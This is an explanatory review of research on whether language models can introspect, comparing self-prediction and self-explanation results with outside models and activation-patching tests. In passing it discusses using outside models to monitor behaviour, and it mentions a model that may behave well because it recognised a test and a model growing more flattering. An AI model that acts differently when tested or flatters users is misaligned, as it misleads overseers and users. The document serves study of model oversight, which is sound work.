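Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount" might internally arrive at "Fuji" and then extract the "u". An outside model that tried this would get the word it would write itself. Self-simulation would also explain why models failed to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, or whether their review of a film would be positive. Both depend on long responses, which a model can't work through internally before giving its one-word prediction.

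### Why the hint results disagree

In their 2024 self-prediction study, Binder and colleagues found that models predict themselves better than outside models do on questions about short answers. This is the advantage reported in the abstract. In a further experiment, they trained models to predict whether an opinion in the prompt, or a follow-up asking "Are you sure?", would change their answers. The models learned to do this better than chance but had no advantage over outside models. Karvonen and colleagues are referring to this second result when they report that the study found no privileged access in the hint setting.

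The paper gives figures only for "Are you sure?", which challenges an answer after the model has given it. Llama 70B was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. GPT-4o's greater general ability could hide a small advantage for Llama, and the paper gives no figures for the swapped roles. The result is therefore better evidence that a strong outside model can match the model's accuracy about itself than that the model has no information of its own.

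Li and colleagues found that a model had a large advantage in explaining its own answers when the explanations concerned planted hints. Qwen3-8B's explanations of its own answers were exactly right 83.4% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B's explanations of Qwen's answers, after training on the same labels, were exactly right 58.1% of the time. But the advantage disappeared when Karvonen and colleagues compared the same two models on CHIVE's claims about ordinary conversations. They trained each model on 23,944 claims about itself and, separately, on the same number about the other model.

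| Source | Model to predict | What the predictor must say | Model's own score | Outsider's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Llama 70B | A property of a short answer | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Binder and colleagues | GPT-4o | A property of a short answer | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| Binder and colleagues | Llama 70B | Whether "Are you sure?" changes the answer | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | The effect of removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% |
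| Karvonen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B | Whether an edit changes a behaviour | No better than the outsider | Matches the model itself |

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs. Privileged access may be fragile. Alternatively, a model may benefit from inside information only after it has learned the target's general habits, which takes longer when the behaviours are varied. If so, more CHIVE data might reveal an advantage. The one relevant comparison showed the opposite pattern, though on a different task. When Li and colleagues trained models to describe the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama's advantage over Qwen was especially large with very little data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final accuracy score, while Qwen reached only 35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

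The form of the questions probably matters more. In the hint task of Li and colleagues, the predictor has to name the letter Qwen would choose without the hint. If Qwen can work out its own answer to the exam question, it has most of the information it needs, whereas Llama would work out Llama's answer. CHIVE's transcripts already include the target's response, and a careful reader can infer a lot from them using general knowledge of how language models behave. The target would also find it difficult to simulate itself, because the responses are long and the label depends on how often a behaviour occurs across many of them.

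Adapter size is a less likely reason. The CHIVE models used rank-64 LoRA adapters, and Guo and colleagues saw no coupling below rank 96. But an adapter of only rank 32 was used for the Llama 70B model that predicted its own behaviour much better than GPT-4o predicted it.

Another CHIVE experiment tested whether information about a model's activations helps a different model predict its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 consult tools that translate the activations into words or labelled features before it judged each claim. None of the three tools improved its predictions about Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B. On the Gemma claims, the tool that writes full sentences mostly made Opus more likely to predict that an edit had no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. The activations may still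 contain useful information that these tools miss. The tools' output often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

### A fresh copy as the outsider

Guo and colleagues used a much closer outside model to check whether explanation training with the behavioural penalty had made their model's new behaviour easier for any model to explain. They trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B on explanations of the changed model, with a penalty that kept the copy's answers close to the changed model's.

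The copy explained the changed model correctly 78.5% of the time. The changed model had scored the same when explaining the starting model, so the new behaviour was no easier to learn from labels than the old. The changed model scored about 88% when explaining itself, higher than the copy's 78.5%.

The copy had better evidence, because all its labels described the model it was being tested on, while the changed model's labels described an earlier version of itself and some were no longer true. The copy still explained the new behaviour less well than the changed model did, so good labels were not enough for an outside model of this kind with this amount of training to match it.

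However, the copy's own behaviour also drifted, and its explanations fitted its own answers better than the changed model's. Some of its errors about the changed model were therefore probably correct descriptions of itself. This supports the idea that training ties a model's explanations to its own behaviour, but it also makes the copy a weaker outside comparison than a model that could distinguish itself from the changed model.

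### Changing the answer from inside

If the model uses its own internal states to explain itself, changing those states should affect both its answer and its explanation. Guo and colleagues tested this with *activation patching*, in which researchers copy some activations from one run of a model into another and measure how the output changes.

They paired exam questions that had the same hint but different answers from the model. Removing the hint changed the answer to one question in each pair and not to the other. They ran the model on a source question, saved its activations at one layer and one position in the text, and inserted them at the corresponding place while the model processed the target question. To see how far the output had moved, they used logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens:

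effect = (logit after patching − logit in target run) ÷ (logit in source run − logit in target run)

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully reproduced the source run's output. For example, if a token's logit is 8 in the source run, 3 in the target run and 5 after patching, the effect is 0.4. The largest effect on the answers in this experiment is about 0.4.

The researchers measured the same patch's effect on the explanation, using the logits for "would change" and "would not change". They repeated this at many layers and positions, then calculated the correlation between the two effects:

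| Version of Qwen3-8B | Correlation between effects on answer and explanation |
|---|---|
| Before explanation training | 0.20 |
| Trained without the behavioural penalty | 0.53 |
| Trained with the behavioural penalty | 0.89 |

In the model that showed coupling, patches that changed the answer also tended to change the explanation. The model trained without the penalty had also learned to give explanations, though they fitted its old behaviour better. Its correlation was lower, so the correlation of 0.89 is unlikely to result just from learning the explanation format.

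Guo and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same activations for its answers and its explanations. The correlation shows that the same places matter for both, but the answer and the explanation could depend on different information in those places. One activation can contain many kinds of information, and a patch transfers all of it, including how the model has interpreted the question.

This result is also limited because the model gave the answers in the table with the hint present, while the explanation is about what it would answer without the hint. The paired questions have the same hint but different answers, so the model can give the hinted letter on at most one of them. An internal signal that the model is following the hint could then push its answer towards the hinted letter and its explanation towards "would change". The model would then be using its own state, but the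 signal wouldn't indicate which letter it would choose without the hint.

The result was weaker when the researchers used the answers without the hint instead. Patching from a "would change" question into a "would not change" question moved the answer and the explanation together, but patching in the opposite direction changed the answer without a corresponding change in the explanation. The largest effects were about half the size of those in the main experiment, and the model trained without the penalty showed no significant correlation in either direction.

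This version is also noisier because, with the hint gone, the researchers patched the last ten tokens of each prompt, which differ between the question and the request for an explanation. That could explain weaker effects in general, but it doesn't obviously explain why only one direction worked. Guo and colleagues don't explain the asymmetry, and they describe their account of the mechanism as incomplete.

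### Other ways to get the same result

Several other processes could make explanations fit a model's current behaviour better than its old behaviour. For example, the behaviour might move towards the explanations. Suppose the starting model answers C without the hint, but the trained model wrongly learns to say that removing the hint would change its answer to B. The same weight changes might also make it answer B without the hint. The explanation would then be true, but only because the behaviour had changed. This would matter to an auditor, because training meant to help the model explain its behaviour would also be altering that behaviour.

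The run with explanation labels from Llama is evidence against a simple version of this account, because Qwen's answers did not become more like Llama's. They could still have made smaller shifts towards whatever Qwen says on individual test questions. The experiment with invented science questions is more informative, because the model's explanations followed new answers that it had never been trained to explain. This shows that behaviour can influence explanations, though the influence might run both ways in the main experiments. Activation patching can't show whether training changed the behaviour or the explanations first, because it changes a state that affects both.

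The answers and explanations might instead both depend on something more general. For example, training might change how the model represents a history question in a way that favours B. The model would then choose B without the hint, and would also say that it would choose B, but it wouldn't be inspecting its own decision. None of the controls rules this out. The patching results are what we would expect if both outputs used the same representation of the question. The fresh copy started with the same representations as the changed model, but its own training could have altered them differently.

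Whether this counts as introspection depends on the definition. It could still give the model an advantage over an outsider, because the outsider would have its own view of the question. But the skill may not extend to behaviour that depends on something other than the model's view of the right answer, such as a tendency to flatter.

The advantage may also arise because the new behaviour is less noisy than the old, and therefore easier to predict. The fresh copy is the best control for this. If lower noise were the cause, the copy should have explained the changed model better than the changed model had explained the starting one, but the two scores were the same. The behavioural penalty also discourages the model from becoming much more certain of its answers. Binder and colleagues controlled for noise in their experiment on GPT-4o's changed behaviour by rebalancing the test prompts.

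### How close should the outsider be?

The strongest criticism of these tests is that the outside model may differ from the model being tested in too many ways. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) compared 21 open-weight models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities they give to the same words and sentences. It tested whether a model's answers predict its own probabilities better than another model with nearly identical knowledge would, and found no evidence that they do.

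By this standard, Qwen must do more than beat Llama at explaining Qwen. Llama might do worse because its knowledge and behaviour differ from Qwen's, and a close relative of Qwen might do as well as Qwen. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models to describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100, its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, but 74.1 after the researchers aligned its activations with the smaller model's. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from similar internal representations, which a close relative can also have.

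One reply to this criticism is that Song, Hu and Mahowald studied models without explanation training, and a failure before training doesn't show that training can't create the ability. Several of the studies here agree that models are bad at explaining themselves until researchers train them to do it. A second reply is that the fresh copy of Qwen3-8B, though a close relative of the model it explained, still did almost ten points worse than that model. This comparison is probably the best available answer on the hint task, although the copy's tendency to describe itself makes the size of the model's advantage hard to interpret.

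In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2026), the same three researchers and Harvey Lederman argue for a stricter definition of introspection. A process counts only if it gives more reliable information about a model's internal states than a third party could get with the same amount of computation or less. They tested models on their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. A model might infer from its own rambling text that its temperature is high, but any other reader could make the same inference.

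The hint task fits this definition poorly, because a third party who can run the model can delete the hint. Binder and colleagues make the same point about their own tasks, which they say have no practical applications. Researchers study such tasks because they can check the answers, and they hope the skill will transfer to questions they can't check. A model with real access to the causes of its behaviour could provide information that a third party can't easily get when no edit can isolate the cause, such as when the model may have behaved well because it recognised a test. None of these experiments shows that training produces such access.

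Guo and colleagues cite *Can LLMs Introspect? A Reality Check* (2026), by Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel, on whether an outside model could simulate behaviour that looks introspective. If one can, accurate reports alone are no evidence of privileged access, however much training improves them. Showing privileged access therefore requires comparing the model with a trained outside model. So far, the model itself has done better in these comparisons on short answers and planted hints, but not on ordinary conversations.

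### Following the behaviour without an advantage

Guo and colleagues describe their main result as evidence for a "different but potentially stronger version of privileged access". They measure coupling by comparing one model's explanations with two sets of behaviour, current and old. Tests for privileged access compare how well two models explain the same set of behaviour. These are different tests, and success on one doesn't guarantee success on the other.

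For example, suppose a model's explanations match its current behaviour 85% of the time and its old behaviour 75% of the time, so they have followed the change. If an outside model trained on examples of the current behaviour also scores 85%, the model has no advantage over it. This could easily happen if the change is visible from outside. If a model has become more flattering, anyone who reads its new responses could predict that the user's opinion now matters more.

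A model can also have an advantage over an outside model even if its explanations haven't kept up with changes in its behaviour. Li and colleagues scored their explainers against the original Qwen3-8B, so their result shows only that the trained Qwen explained the original model better than Llama did.

If a model has no privileged access to its own behaviour, a developer who wants to monitor it can train an outside model to explain its behaviour instead. This leaves the monitored model's weights unchanged, so explanation training can't cause drift in its behaviour. But the outside model needs new examples whenever other training changes that behaviour. If a model's own explanations follow its behaviour, the developer could keep using the old labels, which may save a lot of work even if a freshly trained outside model would be just as accurate.
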